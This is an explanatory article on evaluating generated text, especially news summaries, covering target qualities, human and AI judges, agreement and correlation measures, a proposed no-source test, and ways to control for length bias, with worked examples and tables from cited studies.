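# Defining the Quality to Be Measured Before Evaluating Generated Text, and the Risk of Measuring Preference Instead

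## What is measured when generated text is judged

In natural language generation, a computer program produces text such as summaries, translations, dialogue, or reports written from data. According to Reiter's *NLG Evaluation* (2026), none of the 25 papers at the field's international conference in 1990 included a structured quantitative test. Researchers instead argued for their systems on linguistic or engineering grounds. By 2010 standard evaluation methods existed, and most papers now report scores. A score comes from a judge, either a person or a program, and what it measures depends on what the judge took "good" to mean.

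Summarization shows the difficulty on a small scale. Take an invented news item:

> A water main under Harbour Street burst at 5:40 on Tuesday morning. About 900 homes in Northside have no running water. In Eastfield the water still flows but may be contaminated, and the utility has told residents to boil it before drinking until at least Thursday evening. The pipe dates from 1961. The city council planned to replace it in 2023 but postponed the work to save $2 million. Repairs should finish on Wednesday night.

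Summary A has 18 words: "Eastfield: boil tap water before drinking until at least Thursday evening. Northside: about 900 homes have no water."

Summary B has 60 words: "A burst main beneath Harbour Street has disrupted the water supply in two districts, cutting off about 900 homes in Northside and forcing residents of Eastfield to boil their tap water. The pipe, which dates from 1961, was due for replacement in 2023, but the city council postponed the work to save $2 million. Repairs should finish on Wednesday night."

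Which summary is better depends on who will read it and what they will use it for. An Eastfield resident who needs an alert should get A. Summary B is accurate but omits the Thursday deadline, so a resident who reads that repairs finish on Wednesday night may stop boiling water a day too soon. A council member who needs a briefing before a press conference should get B, because A leaves out the cause and the postponed replacement.

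The *target quality* is the property an evaluator decides to measure before collecting any judgments. For the alert, it might be "gives residents every instruction in the article, in 25 words or fewer". A text's *task-specific quality* is how well it meets the requirements of its task for the given input. A *general preference* is a judge's liking for a kind of text whatever the input or task. Someone who enjoys full, flowing prose will lean towards B, and would do so even if the article were about football. Research papers call this a prior or input-agnostic preference. A company that wants to know which of two chatbots people would rather use may reasonably make liking its target. Measuring liking becomes a problem when an evaluator reports it as success at the task.

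### Protocols and judges

A *protocol* is the full procedure for collecting judgments, including what judges see, what they are asked and how they answer. The least specific protocols ask for an *overall preference judgment*, a single verdict on which text is better, or how good a text is, with no criterion given. Other protocols ask about separate criteria. For summaries, these often include *salience*, the degree to which a summary contains all and only the important information in its source, and *source fidelity* (or faithfulness), whether the source supports everything the summary says. *Factuality* is whether what the summary says is true, regardless of the source. If the newspaper got the age of the pipe wrong, Summary B is still faithful to its source but is less factual.

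The form in which judges answer also varies between studies. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people judged long generated texts. Yes-or-no judgments appeared in 26% of the papers, comparisons of two texts in 22%, Likert scales (whose points carry verbal labels) in 22% and plain numeric scales in 21%.

Protocols also differ in what the judge compares the text with. In *reference-based* judging, the standard is a *reference summary*, usually written by a person. ROUGE, for decades the usual automatic metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with its reference. People can make this comparison more carefully. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke each reference into *content units*, single facts that a judge marks as present or absent in another summary, and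 used the share present as the basic score. In *reference-free* judging, the judge compares the text with the source article or reads the text alone.

A reference text sets a target, even if nobody has stated one, because its writer decided what mattered. If Summary A is the reference, there are three content units: boil the water, do so until at least Thursday evening, and about 900 homes have no water. Summary B contains two of them and scores 0.67. If B is the reference, there are about eight units, and A contains two of them and scores 0.25. Reiter adds that language models now sometimes write better than the people who supplied the references, in which case closeness to the weaker text is a poor sign of quality.

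An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares texts. It needs no reference text and can assess aspects of meaning that word-counting metrics cannot. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracked the use of AI judges in 3,334 papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used them. In 2025, 46% used AI judges and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers reported checking the AI judge against human judgments.

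Overall preference judgments are also used as training data. In preference training, people read two outputs from a language model for the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts these choices by giving each output a number r, its reward. Usually, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is modelled as 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so an output whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of being chosen. The developers then adjust the language model to produce outputs with high rewards, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. (Some methods merge the last two steps.) The reward model is fitted to the choices without the reasons for them, so a preference for longer outputs can influence it as readily as a concern for accuracy. This training complicates any later evaluation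 that asks people which output they prefer, because a *preference-trained model* has already been adjusted to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer.

### Agreement, validity and correlation

Evaluators commonly check their judges by measuring how much the judges agree with one another. One such measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

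*Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) defines *validity* as the degree to which an evaluation agrees with a specified target. Judgments that change at random from one judge to the next cannot be valid, so agreement between judges limits how valid an evaluation can be but does not guarantee validity.

Suppose the target is the number of facts, out of five that a resident needs, that a summary contains. Two judges rate four summaries of 30, 45, 60 and 75 words on a scale from 1 to 5. One judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other gives 2, 3, 4 and 4. The observed disagreement (the average squared difference) is 0.25 and the disagreement expected by chance is 2.25, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/2.25 = 0.89, which most researchers would consider good agreement. But the summaries contain 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the facts, respectively. The judges agree closely because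 both reward length, and their average ratings have a correlation of −0.99 with the target.

Liu and colleagues had the same pool of workers rate summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems under two protocols. In one, the workers saw the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. In the other, they didn't see the article and rated how much they liked the summary. Agreement between workers, measured by alpha, was 0.22 with the article and 0.35 without it. Both figures are low, but agreement was higher under the protocol that could not have measured coverage, since nobody can tell what a summary leaves out of an article they haven't read. The two protocols still ranked the systems similarly. Marking content units raised alpha to 0.76, but that agreement concerns only whether a given fact is present, not whether the reference contained the right facts.

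Agreement between two different measures has the same weakness. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a relevance score for search results that rises and falls with users' clicks. Both may depend on something else, such as whether the search terms appear in a page's title, and so miss relevance in the same way. Unsuitable measures have misled researchers in practice. In early rounds of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, several teams concluded that data about hyperlinks did not help. Hyperlinks help web search a great deal, but the tests used tasks and relevance criteria that did not resemble how people use the web.

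Researchers who want to check an automatic metric or an AI judge usually correlate its scores with human ones, and they can do this in several ways. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, set out the definitions. For *correlation across systems*, one averages each system's scores over all inputs and then correlates the averages. For *correlation within a single input*, one takes the outputs of all the systems for one article, correlates the scores for those, and averages the result over articles. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented case with three systems and two articles:

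| | System P | System Q | System R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1, AI judge's rating | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Article 1, target score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Article 2, AI judge's rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Article 2, target score | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average rating | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Average target score | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The correlation is exactly 1 across systems and exactly 0 within each article, so this judge would pick the best system but would not help pick the best summary of a given article. A correlation across systems also uses few data points, since most datasets cover between a handful and a few dozen systems.

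The choice of correlation measure affects how automatic metrics are ranked. Gao and colleagues applied 12 correlation measures to 32 metrics, and on a widely used summarization dataset no two measures ranked the metrics identically. The rankings differed most when the scores were grouped differently. All of these measures treat the human scores as correct, so if those scores reflect a preference for longer text, the metric that best tracks length will look like the best metric.

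### How often evaluators state the target

Before language models became dominant, papers often failed to define the quality they were measuring in generated text. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers published at specialist conferences between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities under 204 different names, which the researchers reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammaticality, readability, likeness to human writing, and often a mixture. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations, and for 311 they did not report the question that judges answered. The counts of 71 and 15 are approximate because the criteria were hard to sort. In a late trial of the scheme, nine annotators working separately reached an alpha of only 0.12 on which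 criterion a paper had measured. The researchers attributed this partly to how little the papers disclosed.

Naming the dimensions that people judge has since become nearly universal. Of the 2024 and 2025 conference papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand, 98% did so, but only 52% justified the choice of dimensions, and about a quarter cited earlier work in support. The guidelines or task description that judges received appeared in 52% of the papers, and 46% reported a figure for agreement. These percentages are approximate, since the coders matched the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions during training.

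The share of evaluations with a usable statement of the target must be lower than 98%, because Mei and colleagues coded leniently, giving credit for any information at all without asking whether it was sufficient. Their examples of a dimension include preference itself, so a paper could earn the credit by reporting that judges said which text they preferred. A one-word label such as "relevance" or "quality" does not fully define a target quality, and where the guidelines are missing a reader cannot tell what the judges understood by it. The figures for justification and guidelines suggest that the true share is much lower.

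The problem is worse for automatic metrics. Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers. One annotator found that 21% of the mentions specified which criterion the metric was supposed to measure, and a second annotator found 36%. In the rest, the papers used a metric such as ROUGE to represent quality in general.

The same gap appears in the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models, many of which have nothing to do with writing. A benchmark pairs a task with a scoring rule and is offered as evidence about something broader, as when scores on school word problems stand for mathematical reasoning. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks. They found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but they classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, so about four in ten benchmarks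 had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. A written definition helps most with contested terms such as "harmlessness", because without one, two readers can draw different conclusions from the same score. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and here too the reviewers counted generously, accepting even an author's suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

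## How ratings without a stated target came to reflect general preference

Stating a target helps little if raters have no practical way to apply it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the raters who could see the article received an instruction close to the definition of salience, yet they ranked the systems much as raters without the article did. Each rater had to give a single score with no guidance on which facts were important, so in practice the target remained undefined. Liu and colleagues recommend "targeted evaluation", in which evaluators define the quality they intend to measure and choose a protocol that captures it.

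### Four ways of judging the same summaries

Researchers doubted single ratings from online workers well before this. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) repeated an expert evaluation with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the workers' ratings did not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems. Gillick and Liu also asked whether judges can separate a summary's information from the quality of its language. One proposed remedy was to split the judgment into many small decisions, each about whether one piece of content is present. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) argued that such decisions are far less subjective than a single verdict on a whole summary.

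Liu and colleagues refined that method and compared it with three kinds of rating. They used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories paired with short highlights that serve as reference summaries. Mechanical Turk workers gave three judgments of every summary under each protocol.

| Protocol | What judges saw besides the summary | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without the article | Nothing | How good the text seems as a summary of some longer news article |
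| Rating with the article | The article | How well the summary captures the key points, and whether it contains all and only the important ones |
| Similarity to the reference | The reference summary | How similar the information is, whatever the wording |
| Content units | The reference summary and a list of facts taken from it | Whether each fact is present |

In the three rating protocols, a worker saw all the systems' summaries of an article together and scored each from 1 to 5. Rating with the article differed from rating without it in both the material shown and the question asked. This makes a close match between the two sets of ratings more surprising, but it also means the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the article.

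The researchers wrote one content unit for the main clause of each sentence in a reference summary and another for each additional fact. In the additional units, they repeated just enough of the main clause for the unit to make sense alone. This took two to five minutes per summary. Workers then checked each system's summary for the units.

The basic score is the share of units present in a summary, so extra material does not lower it. For the comparison with ratings, Liu and colleagues therefore used a version that penalizes summaries longer than the reference.

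### A worked example

One of the articles is about a football match between Chelsea and Arsenal. Its 29-word reference summary mentions that Chelsea got no penalty when Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina, ran into Chelsea's Oscar, and that Didier Drogba replaced Oscar at half-time. Liu and colleagues drew nine content units from this reference and checked two summaries against them. BRIO is one of the 12 systems. GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, was not trained on the dataset's summaries and worked only from an instruction.

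| Content unit | BRIO | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chelsea received no penalty | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina clashed with Oscar | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina clattered Oscar | Yes | Yes |
| Ospina plays for Arsenal | Yes | No |
| Ospina is a goalkeeper | Yes | No |
| The clash happened inside the box | No | No |
| Oscar is Brazilian | Yes | No |
| Oscar went off at half-time | Yes | No |
| Drogba replaced Oscar | No | No |

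BRIO therefore scores 7/9, or 0.78, and GPT-3 scores 3/9, or 0.33. Workers who rated similarity to the reference also favoured BRIO, by 3.66 to 3.33. Workers who could see the article favoured GPT-3 by 4.00 to 3.33, and workers who could not see it also favoured GPT-3, by 3.66 to 3.33.

These workers did not necessarily choose the worse summary. GPT-3's summary is longer (58 words against 44) and adds that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty and perhaps a red card, which a football fan may well want to know. Both summaries mention that Oscar may have had a concussion, but neither gets credit for this because the reference omits it. Many readers would consider a head injury more important than the name of the substitute.

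The marking also involves some judgment. GPT-3's summary refers to the opposing goalkeeper in a match against Arsenal but never names Ospina. The workers accepted this as saying that Ospina clashed with Oscar, but not that he is a goalkeeper or plays for Arsenal. GPT-3 would get five of the nine units from a consistently lenient marker and one from a consistently strict marker. "Clashed" and "clattered" also describe the same event, so it counts twice.

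### How closely the protocols agreed

Liu and colleagues found these correlations across the 12 systems:

| | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with the article | 0.926 | | |
| Similarity to the reference | −0.061 | −0.247 | |
| Content units (adjusted for length) | 0.048 | −0.093 | 0.762 |
| Average length of summaries | 0.833 | 0.875 | −0.550 |

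Ratings made with the article had a correlation of −0.247 with similarity to the reference, although the two should measure much the same thing because the reference is supposed to contain what matters in the article. With only 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.72 to 0.38, so the result is better read as no clear relationship than as a negative one. The correlation of 0.926 between ratings made with and without the article is more certain, with an interval of about 0.75 to 0.98.

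Workers agreed little with one another under all three rating protocols. Alpha was 0.22 with the article, 0.35 without it, and 0.27 for similarity to the reference. Within a single article, ratings made with and without it correlated at only 0.526, but noise in the ratings limits how high that correlation could be.

A rough calculation shows how much noise limits the correlation. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3α/(1 + 2α), which comes to 0.46 with the article and 0.61 without it. Even if both sets of ratings reflected the same quality, the expected correlation would be about √(0.46 × 0.61) = 0.53, almost the same as the observed figure. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, the ratings made with the article captured nothing consistent beyond what people could judge without it. However, the estimate assumes that different people rated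 under each protocol. Liu and colleagues drew on one pool of workers, and anyone who took part in both would have carried personal tastes from one to the other, raising the correlation.

### How much of the match is due to length

Raters under both protocols favoured systems that wrote longer summaries. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two sets of scores would correlate among systems of equal length. If x is the rating without the article, y the rating with it and z the average length, then

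r(xy, holding z constant) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

= (0.926 − 0.833 × 0.875) / √((1 − 0.833²)(1 − 0.875²))

= 0.197 / 0.268 ≈ 0.74

Liu and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from the published correlations. It suggests that raters with and without the article shared more than a preference for length. But it is based on 12 systems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.93, so the remaining agreement could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

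A second, smaller comparison supports the same conclusion. Workers rated summaries by GPT-3, by three other systems and by the people who wrote the references. The content-unit column gives the basic score, without the adjustment for length.

| Source of the summary | Average words | Rating without the article | Rating with the article | Content units | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
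| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 0.268 | 2.74 |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 0.367 | 2.93 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 0.429 | 3.07 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 0.295 | 2.84 |
| Reference summary | 54.9 | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

Both rating columns rank GPT-3 first and the reference summaries last. But GPT-3 ranks last of the four systems on content units and on similarity to the reference. GPT-3's and BART's summaries had the same average length, so length cannot explain why workers preferred GPT-3 to BART. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 partly on outputs that people rated highly, which may explain why workers who didn't know what the articles said liked its summaries.

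Liu and colleagues also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 articles in this comparison. Within articles, a worker's ratings with the article correlated on average at 0.404 with the same worker's ratings without it, but at only 0.188 with the average rating that other workers gave with the article. So what a worker liked before reading the article predicted that worker's later ratings better than the opinions of others who had read it.

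The gap is suggestive, but four workers is a very small sample, and the comparison isn't quite fair. A person who values clear prose will reward it in every task, and this alone makes people more consistent with themselves than with others. The other workers' ratings were also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. A better benchmark would be how well workers' ratings with the article match their own when they repeat the same task a week later.

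### Other explanations for the match

The same correlation between ratings given with and without the article could arise even if every rater who had the article read it carefully. People can recognise a clear, specific and plausible summary without reading the article, and a system that writes such summaries may also be better at selecting the article's important points.

Favouring longer summaries was partly justified, because they tended to contain more of the facts in the references. Across the 12 systems, whose summaries averaged from about 55 to 78 words, average length has a correlation of 0.76 with the basic content-unit score (again calculated from the published averages).

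Length also accounts for much of the apparent conflict between ratings and references. When the same partial correlation is used to control for length in the table's other figures, the correlation between ratings and similarity to the reference rises from −0.247 to 0.58 for ratings made with the article, and from −0.061 to 0.86 for ratings made without it. The uncertainty is large, and the interval for 0.58 just includes zero. Still, the difference between the ratings and the references may have been mostly about how long a summary should be. The figure of 0.86 also suggests that people who had seen neither the article nor the reference could partly tell, from the summaries alone, which systems came closer to the reference, so their ratings may not have been purely a matter of taste.

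The choice of systems also matters, because all 12 were trained on the same dataset and were of broadly similar quality. If systems select much the same facts but their outputs differ by 20 words, length will strongly influence any ranking of them. The same protocol might detect differences in salience quite well between a strong system and a poor one.

A more serious objection is that the content-unit score depends on the references, which workers liked least. These are website highlights, which may not contain what a reader would want from a summary. A system trained on thousands of them, such as BRIO, also learns which facts the editors tended to choose, an advantage that GPT-3 lacked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such references may not be a true standard of salience. They also note that their method uses one reference for each text and counts all units equally, while the older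 method it is based on used several references and gave some units more weight than others. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024), which takes up their warning, adds that researchers do not yet understand well how reference summaries affect human judgments.

Reference outputs also received low ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), where their overall scores were lower than those of all four models. Annotators in that study also preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem.

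More recent evidence shows that the result depends on which references evaluators use and how they ask for judgements. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human reference summaries from five datasets with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators scored each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and also ranked the six candidates overall. The human summaries beat each model in 66% to 90% of overall comparisons, even though they were shorter relative to their sources. They scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while the GPT and Claude summaries scored higher on coherence. So readers do not always dislike references or favour the longer text.

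That study differs from the 2022 experiment in too many ways to overturn it. The datasets and models are different, and annotators who have just scored a text for informativeness may give informativeness more weight in an overall ranking. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found a similar effect, in which annotators' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when they had checked the outputs for those errors.

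The 2022 experiment gives good reason not to accept a single rating made with the article as a measure of salience, because workers produced nearly the same ranking without the article, which they would need to judge salience. It is much weaker evidence that the workers were wrong about which summaries were better, or that they responded only to length.

People who had the article may have made so little use of it because using it takes effort. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* relays the argument that a judge without a reference has to mentally compose a summary of the source before deciding whether another summary includes the right things. Doing that for a dozen summaries at once is hard, and judging how good each one sounds is much easier.

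### Later tests with AI judges

Later studies have tested parts of this result with AI judges, which can evaluate the same text with and without its source and, in principle, keep no memory between runs. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) removed the article from the input to GPT-3.5 and used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, to measure how well the model's scores still matched those of human experts.

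| Criterion | With the article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.330 | 0.183 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Coherence | 0.346 | 0.291 |
| Fluency | 0.237 | 0.212 |

Without the article, the AI judge's agreement with the experts fell by 45% on relevance, which depends entirely on the article, and by 11% on fluency. This is partly reassuring, because the article clearly influenced the judge. But more than half of the agreement on relevance remained. The AI judge may have relied on features that tend to accompany relevance. The experts' ratings may also have reflected qualities visible without the article, in which case an AI judge that ignored the article would still receive credit for matching them.

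On source fidelity, the source makes a larger difference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three AI judges on statements that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty statements a judge flags and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, so that guessing scores 0.5. Without the source, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, and a more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. (Kumar and colleagues work for Hosho, an AI evaluation company.)

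One example shows why fidelity is hard to assess from the text alone. A user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replies that the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. The AI judge found nothing wrong with this careful-sounding reply in three runs without the passages, but when given them, it pointed out that one includes a price per square foot.

AI judges also keep their general preferences when given a written criterion. *Omni-Reward* (2025) recorded which of two outputs each AI judge chose without a criterion, then asked it to choose again by a stated one. Where the right answer under the criterion conflicted with the judge's earlier choice, accuracy was lower by an average of 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since a pair that a judge gets right without a criterion is likely to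 be easy. Length also still influences judges' choices. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), AI judges chose the longer summary in 74% of decided comparisons, and in 57% once all summaries had to meet a length limit.

These results make the account more plausible, but they don't confirm the figures for human raters because they come from AI judges. Evaluators still ask people to judge coverage without showing them the source text. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) had annotators rank summaries by three models on several questions, including which summary best captured the main details of the event. According to the paper, annotators saw the full article only afterwards, when they checked for factual errors. Their rankings may reliably show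 what people like, but they are weak evidence of what the summaries left out.

### The no-source test

Evaluators can turn the 2022 comparison into a routine check. In a *no-source test*, some judges rate texts without seeing the source, and comparing their ratings with the ordinary ones shows how far the ordinary ratings depend on it. The test is useful for criteria that require the source, such as salience and source fidelity. For qualities of the text alone, the two sets of ratings are expected to match, and a match is not a problem. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual dataset of rated summaries, divides its criteria this way. Raters see only the summary when they judge whether it is comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical, and they use the article when they judge whether the summary is supported, captures the main ideas and is concise.

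The judges should come from the same pool as those in the main evaluation. The evaluator randomly assigns them to three groups, two that see the source and one that does not. All of them rate the same texts and answer the same question, but the instructions for the group without the source explain that it is missing on purpose and that guessing is fine. Using different people in each group keeps memory and personal taste from inflating the agreement between the groups. The second group with the source provides a benchmark by showing how closely ordinary ratings agree when only the people differ.

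It also helps to include a few texts whose faults judges can find only by checking the source. In the burst water main example, the evaluator could swap the two district names in the 18-word alert, so that it tells Northside to boil its water and reports that 900 homes in Eastfield have no water. The altered alert is as short and clear as the original, so judges without the article have no reason to prefer either version, but judges who have the article and use it should rate the altered one far lower.

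The evaluator then compares the groups within each article as well as across systems. A high correlation across systems is not alarming in itself, since better systems may well write more clearly and also select better. The correlation within articles is more informative, provided that the texts for each article differ in quality. Suppose the two groups with the source correlate at 0.60 within articles. These are some possible outcomes (the figures are invented):

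| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ratings without the source correlate at 0.57 with ordinary ratings | The source made almost no difference, so the ratings are poor evidence about salience or fidelity |
| They correlate at 0.57, but at 0.25 among texts of similar length | Length accounts for most of the match |
| They correlate at 0.20 with ordinary ratings | Judges relied heavily on the source |
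| Judges with the source rate planted faults as highly as the originals | Judges did not check the text against the source, whatever the correlations are |

If the two groups with the source barely agree with each other, the test is inconclusive, and the evaluator needs more judges or a more specific question. The test may also need more than 50 articles, because it depends on the size of differences. Shaib and colleagues found the same preferred model in samples of 50 articles as in the full 100, but the size of the preference varied considerably from sample to sample.

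Passing the test does not establish validity, because judges can use the source and still look for the wrong things in it. Failing is more informative, and after a failure the evaluator can try a protocol that makes judges consult the source for each decision, such as asking whether the summary contains each fact on a list drawn from the article.

In a variant for automatic metrics, the evaluator replaces the source with an unrelated one. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, 2026) applied it to COMET, a metric that scores a translation using the original sentence and a reference translation. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced the other two inputs in turn. For German to English, the average score was 0.890 with the correct inputs, 0.846 with the wrong original and 0.428 with the wrong reference. A translation of a different sentence therefore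 kept 95% of its score as long as it matched the reference. Across all the language pairs they tested, replacing the reference changed the score on average more than ten times as much as replacing the original.

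## Setting the length, or correcting for it afterwards

A no-source test can show that ratings follow length, but only after the judges have finished. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by setting a length for the texts beforehand. Length is a good thing to settle first because a word limit is easy to state and check, and because ratings can follow length very closely, as they did across the 12 systems in the 2022 experiment.

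Whether length is part of quality depends on the task. In the Harbour Street example, 18 words suit the resident better, while 60 suit the council member. When someone asks a chatbot an open question, they often don't say how much they want to read, so each judge applies their own standard for length.

### How summarization lost its length limits

Between 2000 and 2015, researchers normally compared news summarizers at a fixed length. They probably took the practice from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of shared tests that specified the length in words or bytes. *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (Sun, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers switched from ROUGE recall to ROUGE F1 when neural systems began to write summaries of varying length. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, so adding text can never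 lower it. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference, and researchers expected it to penalize long summaries.

In practice, F1 corrected for length only above about 100 words. Sun and colleagues tested a program that picks sentences from the article at random. Its F1 was 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85 words, and the 16 systems they re-tested all had average lengths within that range. A system could therefore gain about 0.05 by writing longer summaries, without getting any better at choosing content. Sun and colleagues therefore divided each system's F1 by the score of random selection at the same average length.

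| System | Average length | F1 | F1 of random selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator network with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| Latent extractive model | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| The same model with compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |

Correcting for length reverses two conclusions. Many neural systems had failed to beat the traditional baseline of copying an article's first three sentences, but the pointer-generator network beats it after the correction. Compressing the sentences that the extractive model selects had appeared to make that model worse, but now appears to improve it. The ratio may overcorrect, however. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a system can more easily beat random selection by a wide margin when both produce short summaries.

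They also ran a small test in which workers rated how informative the opening sentences of an article were, on a scale from 1 to 7. They told the workers to assume that a reference summary contained all the key points. As the average length rose from 38 to 92.5 words, the average rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22. The method of choosing content was the same throughout, so better selection could not explain the higher ratings. But the workers weren't wrong to give them, since the longer extracts did contain more information.

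### Limits, matched lengths and separate reporting

DUC gave every system the same maximum length, which made deciding what to leave out part of the task. This works less well if the evaluator cuts off whatever runs over the limit, because a system that puts an important fact last then loses it. A single limit may also suit some inputs badly. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that people want different lengths for different kinds of information, and that summaries of variable length served readers better in task-based tests. An evaluator can set different limits, such as 25 words for an alert and 80 for a briefing, provided that all systems have the same limit for the same input.

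A maximum length doesn't fully remove the influence of length, because texts can still differ below it. In Zarei and colleagues' test, AI judges still somewhat favoured the longer summary when every summary had to meet a limit. A narrow range, such as 70 to 80 words, leaves less room for this preference.

Another option is to compare only texts of similar length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which tested whether AI judges favour machine-written summaries, kept only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, and told the models to write 100. This left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 from WikiSum, another summarization dataset. Matching needs no assumption about how much each extra word affects the score, but it discards data, and what remains may be unusual. Reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail average 55 words, so an article with a 100-word reference is atypical. Matching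 outputs after generation carries a similar risk. If one system is terse and the other wordy, the matched pairs combine the terse system's longest outputs with the wordy system's shortest.

Evaluators can also report length as a separate result, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Two of the 12 systems in their data, GSum and GLOBAL, have almost the same ROUGE-1 F1, at 45.47 and 45.17, but GSum's summaries are about 40% longer. A reader who sees both score and length can choose the system that suits the available space. However, reporting length separately does not correct ratings that already reward it, and readers must still decide how much extra length to accept for a better score.

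### Length penalties

A penalty makes that decision by formula. If f is the basic content-unit score, the length-adjusted version that Liu and colleagues used is

adjusted score = f × e^min(0, (1 − |s|/|r|)/α)

where |s| is the number of words in the summary, |r| is the number in the reference, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is 0 and the score stays the same. For a 78-word summary, a 55-word reference and α = 2:

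1. The summary is 78/55 = 1.418 times as long as the reference.
2. The exponent is (1 − 1.418)/2 = −0.209.
3. The factor is e^−0.209 ≈ 0.81.

A summary of that length containing half the facts would score 0.41 instead of 0.50. A smaller α penalizes length more heavily. With α = 1, the factor would be 0.66.

The adjustment changes the comparison between GSum and GLOBAL considerably. The scores below are averages over 500 articles, multiplied by 100.

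| System | Average words | Content units | Content units (adjusted for length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.47 | 34.87 |
| BRIO | 69.6 | 44.03 | 37.20 |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.40 | 34.07 |

The length penalty shrinks GSum's lead over GLOBAL from 8.07 points to 0.80 and moves GLOBAL from last of the 12 systems to fifth. It does not simply reward brevity, since BRIO ranks first although its summaries are fairly long. GLOBAL loses more than two points even though its average length is almost the same as the references', because the formula applies to each summary separately and shorter summaries cannot make up for the points lost by those that are too long.

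The near-tie between GSum and GLOBAL depends on the choice of α, so it doesn't show that they are equally good. Liu and colleagues chose α to remove the relationship between the score and length, and across the 12 systems the score's correlation with average length falls from 0.76 to 0.06 (calculated from the published averages). Applying the formula to the two systems' average lengths suggests that GSum would lead by roughly 40 to 36 with α = 4, while GLOBAL would lead by roughly 36 to 29 with α = 1. We can't determine from the summaries which α is right for a particular reader.

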